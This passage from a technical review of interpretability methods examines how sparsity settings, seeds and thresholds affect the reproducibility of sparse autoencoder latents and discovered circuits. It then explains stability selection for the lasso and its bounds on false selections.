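| Gemini, 4,096 latents (Peng and colleagues) | 72.6%, similar direction in every larger SAE | 59.7%, similar activations in every larger SAE |
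| Handwritten digits (Jedryszek and Crook) | 48.3%, similar decoder direction | 1.7%, encoder and decoder both agree |

The last row shows the largest gap. The pairing method matters little, but also requiring the encoder directions to match can change the result greatly, because paired latents from two SAEs may add the same thing to the reconstruction but fire on different inputs.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that similarity in decoder direction and similarity in firing can disagree completely, even if both SAEs reconstruct every input exactly. Suppose each SAE has two latents with the same decoder direction, one for words starting with a capital L and one for those starting with a lowercase l. The capital latent in one SAE and the lowercase latent in the other have a cosine of 1, but they never fire on the same word. Now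 suppose two perpendicular features always occur together at equal strength. If we compare the first SAE's latent for one feature with the second SAE's latent for the other, their cosine is 0, but they fire on exactly the same inputs.

Suvorikova and colleagues also calculate how splitting a latent affects activation similarity. If a narrower latent takes over a share $s$ of the original's squared activation, its similarity to the original is $\sqrt{s}$. If a latent splits into two equal halves, each has a similarity of 0.71 to the original and just passes a cut-off of 0.7. If it splits into three equal parts, each has a similarity of 0.58 and the original counts as lost, even though the parts together cover the same inputs in both cases.

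The cut-off matters just as much for directions, especially when sparsity changes. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, one dictionary has six latents for three colours and three shapes, and a sparser one has nine latents for combinations such as "blue square". If the six directions are perpendicular and equally strong, each combination has a cosine of 0.707 with its colour and with its shape. A researcher using a cut-off of 0.7 could pair all six latents with different combinations and report that every latent had survived, but with a cut-off of 0.75 they would report that none had. Combinations have replaced all six latents, so a match rate at 0.7 can hide the change that sparsity is supposed to cause.

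One way to detect this is to count a match only if neither latent has another partner above the cut-off, which would reject every pair in the example. Peng and colleagues tried this rule on SAEs trained on different data, and the match rates fell only slightly, from 26–59% to 25–57%. Such blends may therefore be uncommon, but those SAEs all had the same $k$. Lim and colleagues instead checked matches by comparing when the latents fired. At a $k$ of 64 or 128, a stable latent's activations had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of its match and at most 0.03 with those of the next-best candidate. This is good evidence that a decoder match usually identifies the same latent when only the seed has changed.

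The choice of rule affects the percentages more than it affects comparisons between designs. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cut-off, the stable share fell for every design, but the designs ranked in the same order.

### Which latents survive

Latents that fire often tend to be more reproducible, though studies disagree about how much. Peng and colleagues studied six SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, three for each of two embedding models. When they compared a random latent that survived in every larger SAE with a random one that didn't, the surviving latent fired more often in 80% to 92% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Lim and colleagues found a much weaker relationship. Their equivalent of Peng and colleagues' figure was 61% on Pythia-70M and no better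 than chance on GPT-2 Small. But they excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, and the relationship may be strongest among the rarest latents. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents appeared in every run and the rarest in only one, but that many latents found in only one run fired more often than widely shared ones.

The evidence on importance is more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable latents firing less often. Switching off the stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions. Lim and colleagues found that the rise in error when a latent is removed predicts its stability much better than how often it fires.

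Suvorikova and colleagues reached a similar result without a cut-off. They weighted each latent by its energy (its average squared activation) and measured the disagreement between seeds on three small language models. The strongest latents, which together had half the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the disagreement, while the weakest, with only a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%.

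In Lim and colleagues' study, the best single predictor of a latent's stability was crowding, measured by how close its decoder direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded latents were more likely to reappear, although the researchers had expected them to be less stable because training would have more ways to arrange them. A stable latent was more crowded than an unstable one in about 82% of comparisons. Combining this measure with five others from a single training run raised the figure to 87%. At a $k$ of 256, all six together reached only 71%, so researchers can't rely on such a predictor to work equally well at every sparsity level.

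Unstable latents also detect word fragments, capital letters or punctuation more often than stable ones do. In Gerasimov and colleagues' automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. But some latents that appear in only one run seem meaningful. Paulo and Belrose describe one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Yet its similarity to its counterpart in the other SAE was only 0.10, so a researcher who reported only reproducible latents would discard it.

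Most of this evidence comes from changing the seed or the dictionary size, and it may not carry over fully to a change in L0, because a latent's frequency itself depends on sparsity. In a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 raises the average latent's frequency from about 0.2% of tokens to about 0.5%. The extra activations come from latents that previously fell just outside the top 32, which are not necessarily the ones that were already common.

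### Whether conclusions about usefulness survive

People who use SAEs often care less about individual latents than about how well the SAE works for a task, and that also changes with L0. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs on several tasks and found that no sparsity level was best for all of them.

SAEs with a low L0 scored better on interpretability, measured by how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when it fires. SAEs with a higher L0 kept more of the original model's performance. They also did better on a test of whether changing a few latents can make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still giving its language as French.

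Two closely related tests favoured different sparsity levels. In one, Karvonen and colleagues tried to remove a misleading signal from a classifier, such as gender from a classifier of professions, by switching off latents. An L0 of 20 to 200 usually worked best. In the other, they switched off the latents for one category and checked whether only that category's classifier got worse. A higher L0 usually worked better in this test, and they called the difference confusing. Someone who ran only one of the tests could draw the wrong conclusion about which L0 separates concepts best.

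The relationship between two measures can also change. For *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs, six sparsity levels and three language models. They tested whether the more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering a model towards a concept, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two measures rank every pair of SAEs in the same order and −1 if they rank every pair in opposite orders.

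| L0 (approximate) | Correlation between interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

The two measures agreed on 81 of the 105 pairs of SAEs at an L0 of about 50, but on only 41 at an L0 of about 520. A researcher who studied only very sparse SAEs could reasonably conclude that interpretable latents are good for steering, but dense SAEs show no sign of this.

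The trend is less certain than it looks in the table. Each correlation comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the one at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. The 15 SAEs also come from three language models, so a model that happens to score well on both measures would raise the correlation even if interpretability made no difference within any one model. The correlation across all 90 SAEs was 0.30, but it fell to about zero when Wang and colleagues steered only with latents that strongly affected the model's next-token predictions, so the correlation depends on the choice of latents as well as on L0.

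### A fuller test of sparsity

Peng and colleagues' comparison is direct, but it covers embedding models and one SAE design, with two values of $k$ at each size. Some indirect evidence comes from language models. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B and tested whether one layer's latents could stand in for those of the next. The substitution worked badly in the early layers, where the public SAEs they used had very different L0s (141, 59 and 125 in three consecutive layers). The results improved considerably when they chose SAEs with more similar L0s. In a separate test on two later layers, pairing worked best at an L0 of about 70.

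Those results mix the effect of sparsity with real differences between layers. They may also be too favourable, because the public Gemma SAEs all started from the same random seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from the team that trained them. Using these SAEs to compare different L0s on a single layer would have the same problem. The shared seed could make latents appear to survive a change of sparsity even if they would not survive a change of seed.

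A better test would be to train SAEs of one size on one layer of a language model, with several seeds at each of several L0s, then compare the match rate between two sparsity levels with the match rate between seeds at each level. It should also report results for more than one match cut-off and compare when the latents fire, so that latents that blend features aren't counted as surviving features.

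A first version might need no new training, because Lim and colleagues already have SAEs from three seeds at each value of $k$, all trained on the same data. They compared only SAEs with the same $k$, but their SAEs give nine pairs that combine a $k$ of 64 with a $k$ of 128, as well as three pairs at each value. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs would allow a similar comparison for TopK at four values of $k$ and for JumpReLU at three sparsity levels. The JumpReLU comparison would be especially informative. Stability across seeds hardly changed with sparsity for those SAEs, but the latents that were stable at an L0 of 29 may not be the ones that were stable at 93.

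## Whether circuits survive a change of threshold

A comparison of circuit sizes can reverse when the required faithfulness changes. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained a standard version of GPT-2 Small and a version robust to adversarial attacks, then looked for the smallest circuit that reproduces a given share of each model's behaviour on one task. At 70% faithfulness, the standard model needed 512 edges and the robust model 1,000. At 85%, both needed 1,000. At 95%, the standard model needed 16,000 and the robust model 2,000.

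### Two faithfulness curves that cross

Both models started from the same public checkpoint and trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. For the robust model, half the weight in the training loss went to inputs altered by an attack. The attack shifted each token's embedding by up to a tenth of the average embedding length, in whatever direction made the model's predictions worse. The task was indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Both models were correct on more than 99% of prompts, so a difference in skill can't explain the difference in circuit size.

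The full graph has 32,491 edges between 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Elimadi scored every edge with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching an edge. Elimadi then kept the highest-scoring edges as the circuit and had the other edges carry signals from a prompt with the names swapped. The table shows the first circuit size that reached each target, for the main pair of models and for a second pair trained on different text.

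| Faithfulness | Standard | Robust | Standard, second corpus | Robust, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

In the main pair, the standard model's faithfulness rises steeply over the first few hundred edges and levels off after reaching 85% to 90%, while the robust model's rises more slowly at first but keeps climbing. This may be because the standard model relies on a few strong edges and many weak ones. Its circuit at 95% faithfulness contains about half of all the edges in the graph.

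Which model is simpler therefore depends on how much of the behaviour someone wants to explain. Averaging over circuit sizes doesn't settle the question, because the area under the faithfulness curve favours the standard model (0.87, compared with 0.60 for the robust one) even though the standard model has the much larger circuit at 95%. Counting SAE latents favours the robust model, which had 1,196 active at the relevant positions in the IOI prompts, compared with 1,612 for the standard model.

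The table's result at 95% is more reliable than its result at 70%. Elimadi tested only a coarse series of sizes, so "1,000" means somewhere between 513 and 1,000. The standard model's lead at 70% is a single step in that series, and the order is reversed in the second pair. The gap at 95% is three steps in the main pair, and it also appeared in the second pair and for all four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks.

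Elimadi treats anything below 85% faithfulness as a partial subgraph rather than a circuit. Under that rule, the ranking never reverses and only goes from a tie to a large gap. But 85% is also a choice, and researchers have interpreted circuits with much lower faithfulness, such as the subject-verb agreement circuits mentioned earlier, at 21%. Comparing two models at that level would be weak evidence of which has the smaller circuit at 85%.

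The edges are more stable here than the size rankings. Elimadi ranked the edges once per model, so a higher target only adds edges to those already in the circuit.

### Noise in the edge scores

That ranking is an estimate that can change with the prompts. Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a statistical problem, in which researchers use a sample of prompts to estimate each edge's average effect over all possible prompts of that kind. When they computed exact effects in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP, the simpler method that EAP-IG builds on, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

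Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce these figures to about 5% and more than 10% of the mean, but edges near the cut-off could still be missed. If an edge's true average is 5% above the cut-off and its estimate has a standard error of 10%, the estimate will fall below the cut-off in roughly three samples out of ten. For an edge at twice the cut-off, this will almost never happen.

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits by rerunning circuit discovery on 100 bootstrap samples, each made by picking prompts from the original set with replacement. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. Overlap was lower in Llama 3.2 1B than in GPT-2 Small.

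Generating new data sets instead gave an average of 0.790, and paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.799. Resampling lowered the average more than new prompts did, perhaps because a bootstrap sample typically contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original set. The paraphrasing average excludes subject-verb agreement, for which the researchers wrote no paraphrases. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under bootstrap resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

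### The analyst's settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. The table shows six circuits from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B for the Greater-Than task. In this task, the model must complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The number of shared edges can be calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

| Settings | Edges | Jaccard index with first circuit | Edges shared with first circuit | Share of inputs where circuit and model differ |
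|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on inputs, summed scores, mean values patched in | 28 | 1 | 28 | 19% |
| Same, but values from a corrupted prompt patched in | 16 | 0.571 | 16 | 20% |
| EAP, corrupted prompt | 23 | 0.417 | 15 | 20% |
| Gradients at the two end points only, corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.419 | 13 | 20% |
| EAP-IG on activations, corrupted prompt | 17 | 0.098 | 4 | 20% |
| EAP-IG on inputs, median score, corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.086 | 3 | 20% |

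The second circuit lies entirely inside the first, so its index of 0.571 reflects only their difference in size. The last circuit shares only three of its ten edges with the first, so the choice of settings also changed which edges were included. Yet the outputs of all six circuits differ from the model's about equally often.

For IOI on the same model, the overlap fell as low as 0.071, but this is weak evidence of instability. Those circuits had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of inputs, so none of them explained the behaviour well.

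We can't tell from these figures how much of the disagreement comes from sparsity, because Méloux and colleagues varied the pruning rule only together with other settings. The figures for data noise are averages over three models and three tasks, while those for analyst choices come from single, very small circuits, so the two aren't directly comparable.

### A better score and the problem of templates

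Some of the data noise comes from the scoring method and can be reduced. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, start from the way EAP-IG moves the input from a corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps. If $a_k$ is an activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient of the output with respect to it, EAP-IG and their method, CEAP, score the activation as

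$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

Suppose an activation changes over two steps. In the first, it rises from 0 to 1 while the gradient is 2. In the second, it stays at 1 while the gradient is 0. CEAP gives the activation a score of 2, which is the amount it added to the output. EAP-IG gives it a score of 1, because it multiplies the total change, 1, by the average gradient, also 1. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the size of their effect, while EAP-IG may not.

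Both methods were tested on four models and three tasks, using four samples of 1,000 prompts for each wording. Across a range of circuit sizes, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. CEAP's circuits were also about as faithful, so it didn't gain stability by reliably choosing irrelevant edges.

A better score doesn't help with differences between templates, the sentence patterns that researchers fill with different words. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 Small. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and almost none across groups. Averaging scores over both groups would give a circuit whose edges depend on how many prompts come from each. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers may never find one circuit for a whole task, because a task can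 have endless templates.

Méloux and colleagues found a much higher overlap, 0.80, after paraphrasing. Their circuits came from averages over many prompts, and their paraphrases may have changed sentence structure less.

Wu and colleagues also found a problem with faithfulness targets on single prompts. For one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges reproduced the model's behaviour with an error of about 27%, but larger circuits had errors of up to about 8,000%. Faithfulness divides the discrepancy by the size of the model's own response, so a modest discrepancy can produce a very large error when that response is small. Wu and colleagues therefore record the worst error at the chosen size or any larger one. Otherwise, a researcher who stops at the first size to reach a target could report a success that disappears when the circuit grows.

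### Different edges with the same function

Low overlap between circuits doesn't prove that they do different things. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Each sequence contains five random words followed by a target word. When the five words appear again later in the sequence, the model must produce the target. The researchers built versions of the task from rarer and more common words, then extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

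The circuit-discovery method ACDC removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold $\tau$. Whether it removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed, so a circuit found at a higher threshold may contain edges that are missing from one found at a lower threshold. This can't happen when edges are ranked once and the threshold only sets where to cut the ranking.

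Fresh data changed the circuits even when the threshold and the kind of words stayed the same. The average overlap was 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. For circuits from different kinds of words, the overlap was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower. That difference was statistically clear, and someone who looked only at the edges might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

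The researchers added the edges found for just one version to the edges that appeared in every version's circuit. The added edges improved accuracy on the other versions, on average, 81% as much as on their own version in the smallest model and 97% as much in the largest. This suggests that edges found only with rare words, for example, do little that is specific to rare words.

This ratio, which they call transfer efficiency, also changed little when they changed the threshold, so the conclusion about function held. Moving $\tau$ to the next value above or below the chosen one, a factor of about 2.5, changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three but transfer efficiency by at most 5.5 percentage points. The test covers only a small part of their sweep, in which $\tau$ varied by a factor of 10,000, and transfer efficiency doesn't measure the circuit's overall accuracy.

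The researchers also found that 85% to 100% of the known copying mechanism, which consists of attention heads that look at the previous token and heads that match repeated text, appeared in every version of the circuit. But the edges common to every version recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, while the edges shared by most versions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. A strict rule of reporting only persistent structure would therefore leave out edges that the circuit needs. This result is about persistence across inputs, and a test across thresholds might come out differently.

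Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules used different groups of components. Using the same methods, they found that these groups differed in both structure and function.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' result weakens Wu and colleagues' inference from separate circuits to separate algorithms. It doesn't refute the inference, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the sequence pattern, whereas Wu and colleagues changed the sentence pattern. Wu and colleagues also describe one case in which they patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage a plural verb, but the patch encouraged a singular one. Transfer tests on many pairs of templates would show how common such reversals are.

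A faithfulness threshold means different things in different evaluations. Some researchers keep every connection leaving a selected component, while others keep only the selected edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every connection could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A high score from that method supports claims about which components matter but is poor evidence for the particular edges selected.

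### Circuits from a lasso

Another way to find circuits is to use the lasso. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) predict each component's activation from those of earlier components, with an L1 penalty on the coefficients, and treat every nonzero coefficient as an edge. Their method, CircuitLasso, doesn't use patching, so it takes much less compute for SAEs with tens of thousands of latents.

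In a test on 16 small transformers with known circuits, CircuitLasso added an average of 0.44 false edges per circuit and missed 1.90 true ones. The circuits have 2 to 8 edges, with an average of 3.3, so it missed more than half of the true edges. EAP-IG missed half and added slightly more false edges. A weaker penalty would probably recover some of the missing edges and add more false ones, so an edge's absence from a CircuitLasso graph is weak evidence that the connection doesn't exist.

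Correlated predictors also cause problems, as in the earlier decoy example. In GPT-2 Small, CircuitLasso linked a latent for "hunger/thirst" to a later one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this a spurious correlation that probably arises because the two often appear in the same sentences. The penalty can't reliably remove such an edge because it depends on how well one latent predicts another, not on whether one causes the other.

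The researchers then made a further selection for the published diagram. They chose the starting latents and their parents to make the illustration readable, without a fixed limit on the number of latents or a common cut-off for coefficients. Their solver already moves through a series of penalties, using each solution as the starting point for the next, so reporting the range of penalties at which each displayed edge appears would take little extra work.

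### Skipped steps in transcoder circuits

When a circuit's nodes are latents, the sparsity used to train the dictionary can change the circuit's path from input to output. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to skip intermediate steps, because their latents can write to several layers.

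Suppose the first layer of a model computes A from the input, and the second computes B from A. A transcoder that follows these steps needs two active latents, one in each layer. But a single latent in the first layer could write A to the first layer's output and B to the second's. Both versions reconstruct the model exactly, but the second uses one fewer active latent, so it has a lower loss under any positive penalty on the number of active latents. Its graph shows B coming straight from the input, although removing A from the model would also remove B.

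In a toy model that computes Boolean functions, Lange and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps. This resembles feature absorption, since even a very weak penalty is enough to favour the shortcut. A researcher could therefore find the same wrong route at many penalties. On real language models, cross-layer transcoders and transcoders trained separately for each layer sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Lange and colleagues call this evidence, which came from a one-week research sprint, preliminary. Shorter routes are also part of the appeal of cross-layer transcoders, which can use one latent to represent a computation spread over many layers.

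Single-layer transcoders can misrepresent a computation too. In an example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, a one-layer network computes absolute values with two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative. On a list of ten nonzero numbers, ten neurons are active. If that list appears often in the data, a sparse transcoder could use one active latent for the whole list instead of ten, even though the network handles each number separately.

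In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that the form of the sparsity limit also affects which layers the active latents are in. They trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 36 layers. One design allowed ten active latents in every layer. Their own design allowed 360 in total and let training decide where to use them. It used an average of 14.4 in the sixteenth layer and only 0.9 in the last, so counting active latents to find where the model does most of its computation would give different answers for the two designs. The third layer had 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the ability of early latents to write to all later layers with little extra overhead, which also makes skipping steps attractive.

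The new design had the highest replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input without passing through reconstruction errors.

| Design | Active latents per token | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.617 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.589 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 0.578 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 0.577 |

The JumpReLU transcoder was meant to use 360 active latents, but its sparsity penalty weakened as it approached that number, and the count stopped falling at 452. The extra latents may partly explain why it ranked second. When both used 360 active latents, the new design clearly scored better than TopK within each layer.

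However, a higher replacement score doesn't mean that the graph shows the right steps, because a transcoder that skips steps could score higher than one that follows them. Suppose errors supply a tenth of the incoming influence at every node. A route through one latent then keeps $0.9^2$, or 81%, of its influence free of errors, while a route through three latents keeps $0.9^4$, or about 66%.

Zhuo and colleagues also trained versions with between 180 and 720 active latents per token, and found that reconstruction error fell by about 9% each time the number of active latents doubled. Tracing the same prompts through each version would show whether the routes change with sparsity. One could then check whether any of the routes are right by comparing them with the effects of patching the model itself.

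### Sparsity in the model's own weights

Sparsity can also be part of the model's training. Leo Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most of the weights are zero, and found that these models have smaller circuits for individual tasks. Here two sparsity settings produce two different networks, so a circuit's absence from one isn't evidence against its presence in the other.

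Wu and colleagues used these models to test whether sparsity makes a model handle different templates with one circuit. On two programming tasks, including choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text, the sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates rose substantially as the number of nonzero weights fell. Overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, by an amount comparable to the rise between templates on the quotation-mark task, so the greater overlap between templates may not mean that their circuits were merging.

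Wu and colleagues suggest that the sparser models may reuse the same components for unrelated purposes. Part of the increase in overlap could also be chance, because fewer nonzero weights may leave fewer edges to choose from. Two random circuits of 200 edges have an expected overlap of about 0.01 if drawn from 10,000 edges, and about 0.11 if drawn from 1,000. Comparing the measured overlaps with those of random circuits drawn from each model's usable edges would separate this effect from real sharing.

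## Stability selection and its use on circuits and features

Comparing two SAEs or two circuits shows how much they differ, but a researcher still has to decide which latents or edges to report. Statisticians faced the same problem with the lasso, whose selected variables can change with the penalty or small changes in the data. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) proposed running the selection many times and keeping the variables selected most often. Under certain assumptions, this method also limits the expected number of false selections.

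### The algorithm

The analyst chooses a range of penalties and a cutoff $\pi$ between 0.5 and 1, and then follows these steps:

1. Draw a random half of the observations.
2. Run the lasso on that half at every penalty in the range, and record which variables it selects at each.
3. Repeat this with new random halves, usually about 100 times.
4. For each variable $j$ and penalty $\lambda$, calculate $\hat\Pi_j(\lambda)$, the share of half-samples in which the lasso selected the variable.
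5. Keep every variable for which $\max_\lambda \hat\Pi_j(\lambda) \ge \pi$.

The last step takes the maximum over penalties, so a variable has to reach the cutoff at only one penalty. Stability selection therefore tests whether a selection persists across samples of the data, not across penalties. Someone who thinks sparsity sets the level of description could accept the method, because it can keep a variable that appears at only one level.

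Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a vitamin-producing bacterium. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so any shuffled gene the lasso selected was a false selection. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. When they instead ranked genes by how often they were selected across random half-samples, the top four were all unshuffled. When there are more variables than observations, fitting 100 half-samples takes about 25 times as much computation as one fit to the full data, or about three times as much as tenfold cross-validation.

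### The bound on false selections

Let $p$ be the number of candidate variables, and let $q$ be the average number that the lasso selects on a half-sample at one or more penalties in the range. If $V$ is the number of irrelevant variables that stability selection keeps, then

$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

The bound assumes that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, which means roughly that the lasso does not tend to favor some of them over others. It also assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing. Together, these assumptions imply that the lasso selects any given irrelevant variable on a half-sample with probability at most $q/p$.

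The rest of the proof splits the data into two separate halves. The halves are independent, so the lasso selects an irrelevant variable on both with probability at most $(q/p)^2$. A variable selected in 90% of half-samples must be selected on both halves in at least 80% of splits. In general, a variable selected in a share $\pi$ of half-samples must be selected on both halves in at least a share $2\pi-1$ of splits. By Markov's inequality, an irrelevant variable reaches this share with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$. Summing over at most $p$ irrelevant variables gives the bound.

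Suppose a researcher uses the lasso to find which of an SAE's 16,384 latents help predict whether a text is in French. If $q$ is 100 and $\pi$ is 0.9, the bound is $100^2/(0.8 \times 16{,}384)$, or about 0.76, so the expected number of false latents is fewer than one. The table shows the bound for other values.

| Average number selected, $q$ | Cutoff 0.6 | Cutoff 0.75 | Cutoff 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
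| 50 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 12 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 305 | 122 | 76 |

Doubling $q$ quadruples the bound. A "false" latent here is one irrelevant to the label. The bound is for a fixed dictionary, so it doesn't show whether the latents match the model's own features.

### Decoys that keep coming back

Exchangeability fails if some irrelevant variables are correlated with the relevant ones, as in the earlier decoy example. Resampling changes the observations but leaves these correlations much the same, so the lasso can select the same decoy repeatedly. In *2D Stability Selection*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026) simulated 1,000 variables, of which five mattered and ten were decoys. On average, the lasso selected the decoys in 47% of half-samples and the four weaker relevant variables in 56%. With frequencies this close, a cutoff low enough to keep the relevant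 variables could easily admit decoys.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's answer is the randomised lasso, which gives each variable its own random penalty in every fit. In the earlier example, $y = x_1 + x_2$, and the decoy $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.6 with each true variable. Suppose each variable's penalty is $\lambda$ or $2\lambda$ with equal probability. If only the true variables are in the model, the decoy's dot product with the residual is 0.6 times the sum of the true variables' penalties. The decoy enters if this exceeds its own penalty.

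When the decoy's penalty is $\lambda$, it always enters, because the dot product is at least $1.2\lambda$. When its penalty is $2\lambda$, it enters only if both true variables also have a penalty of $2\lambda$, which makes the dot product $2.4\lambda$. At small values of $\lambda$, the lasso therefore selects the true variables in every fit and the decoy in five-eighths of them. A cutoff of 0.9 removes the decoy, but 0.6 keeps it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that stability selection with the randomised lasso can find the right variables even if the irrepresentable condition fails, as long as the relevant coefficients are large enough and small groups of predictors are not too close to redundant.

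Nouraie and colleagues instead add random noise to the predictors, which on average works like adding a ridge penalty. In their simulation, moderate noise reduced the decoys' selection frequency to 9% and left a clear gap between them and the relevant variables. A lasso with an ordinary ridge penalty and no added noise also excluded the decoys. But a ridge penalty can't fix the example with $y = x_1 + x_2$, because it shrinks the true variables' coefficients further and leaves more of $y$ for the decoy to explain.

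### Weaker assumptions and integrated paths

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove both assumptions by bounding the number of rarely selected variables that get through, whether or not they are relevant. They always run the selection on both halves of a split. Suppose the lasso selects 50 of 1,000 variables on average, and call a variable rare if the lasso selects it in at most 5% of half-samples. With a cutoff of 0.6, their procedure keeps, on average, at most a quarter as many rare variables as a single half-sample does.

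This result holds for any selection method, but it doesn't cover a decoy that the lasso selects half the time. Shah and Samworth also prove tighter bounds under mild assumptions about how selection frequencies are distributed. With 50 splits, one of these tighter bounds is about 0.26 in the French example, down from 0.76.

Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, argue that stability selection is usually too cautious. In one of their simulations, 20 of 1,000 variables were relevant. The cross-validated lasso found about 14 of them along with more than 50 false ones, while stability selection usually made no false selections but found few of the relevant variables. They replace the maximum over penalties with an average of

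$$(2\hat\Pi_j(\lambda)-1)^m \quad \text{where } \hat\Pi_j(\lambda) \ge 0.5, \text{ and } 0 \text{ elsewhere},$$

with $m$ equal to 2 or 3. This gives much tighter bounds on false selections. On data about 125 proteins in prostate cancer, with a target of at most one expected false selection, the original method kept 4 proteins and the two new versions kept 8 and 10.

Averaging also fits better with the view that researchers should report only what persists across penalties. Suppose the lasso selects variable A in every half-sample, but only over a tenth of the penalty range, and selects variable B in 75% of half-samples over the whole range. The original rule ranks A first because A's maximum selection frequency is 1 and B's is 0.75. Averaging with $m=2$ gives A a score of 0.1 and B a score of $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so B ranks first. The bound still assumes, roughly, that the lasso selects no irrelevant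 variable more often than the average variable, so decoys remain a problem.

More recent work applies the integrated version beyond the lasso. *Nonparametric IPSS* (Melikechi, Dunson and Miller, 2024) uses importance scores from random forests and gradient boosting, which can detect nonlinear relationships. *Causal Stability Selection* (2026) adapts it to find variables that change the effect of a treatment.

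All of these methods still require the analyst to make choices. In the original version, the cutoff, $q$ and the target number of errors depend on one another. To keep the bound at 1 with 16,384 variables, an analyst can allow a $q$ of about 114 with a cutoff of 0.9, but only about 57 with a cutoff of 0.6. The analyst also has to set a lower limit on the penalty, because the lasso selects more and more variables as the penalty approaches zero.

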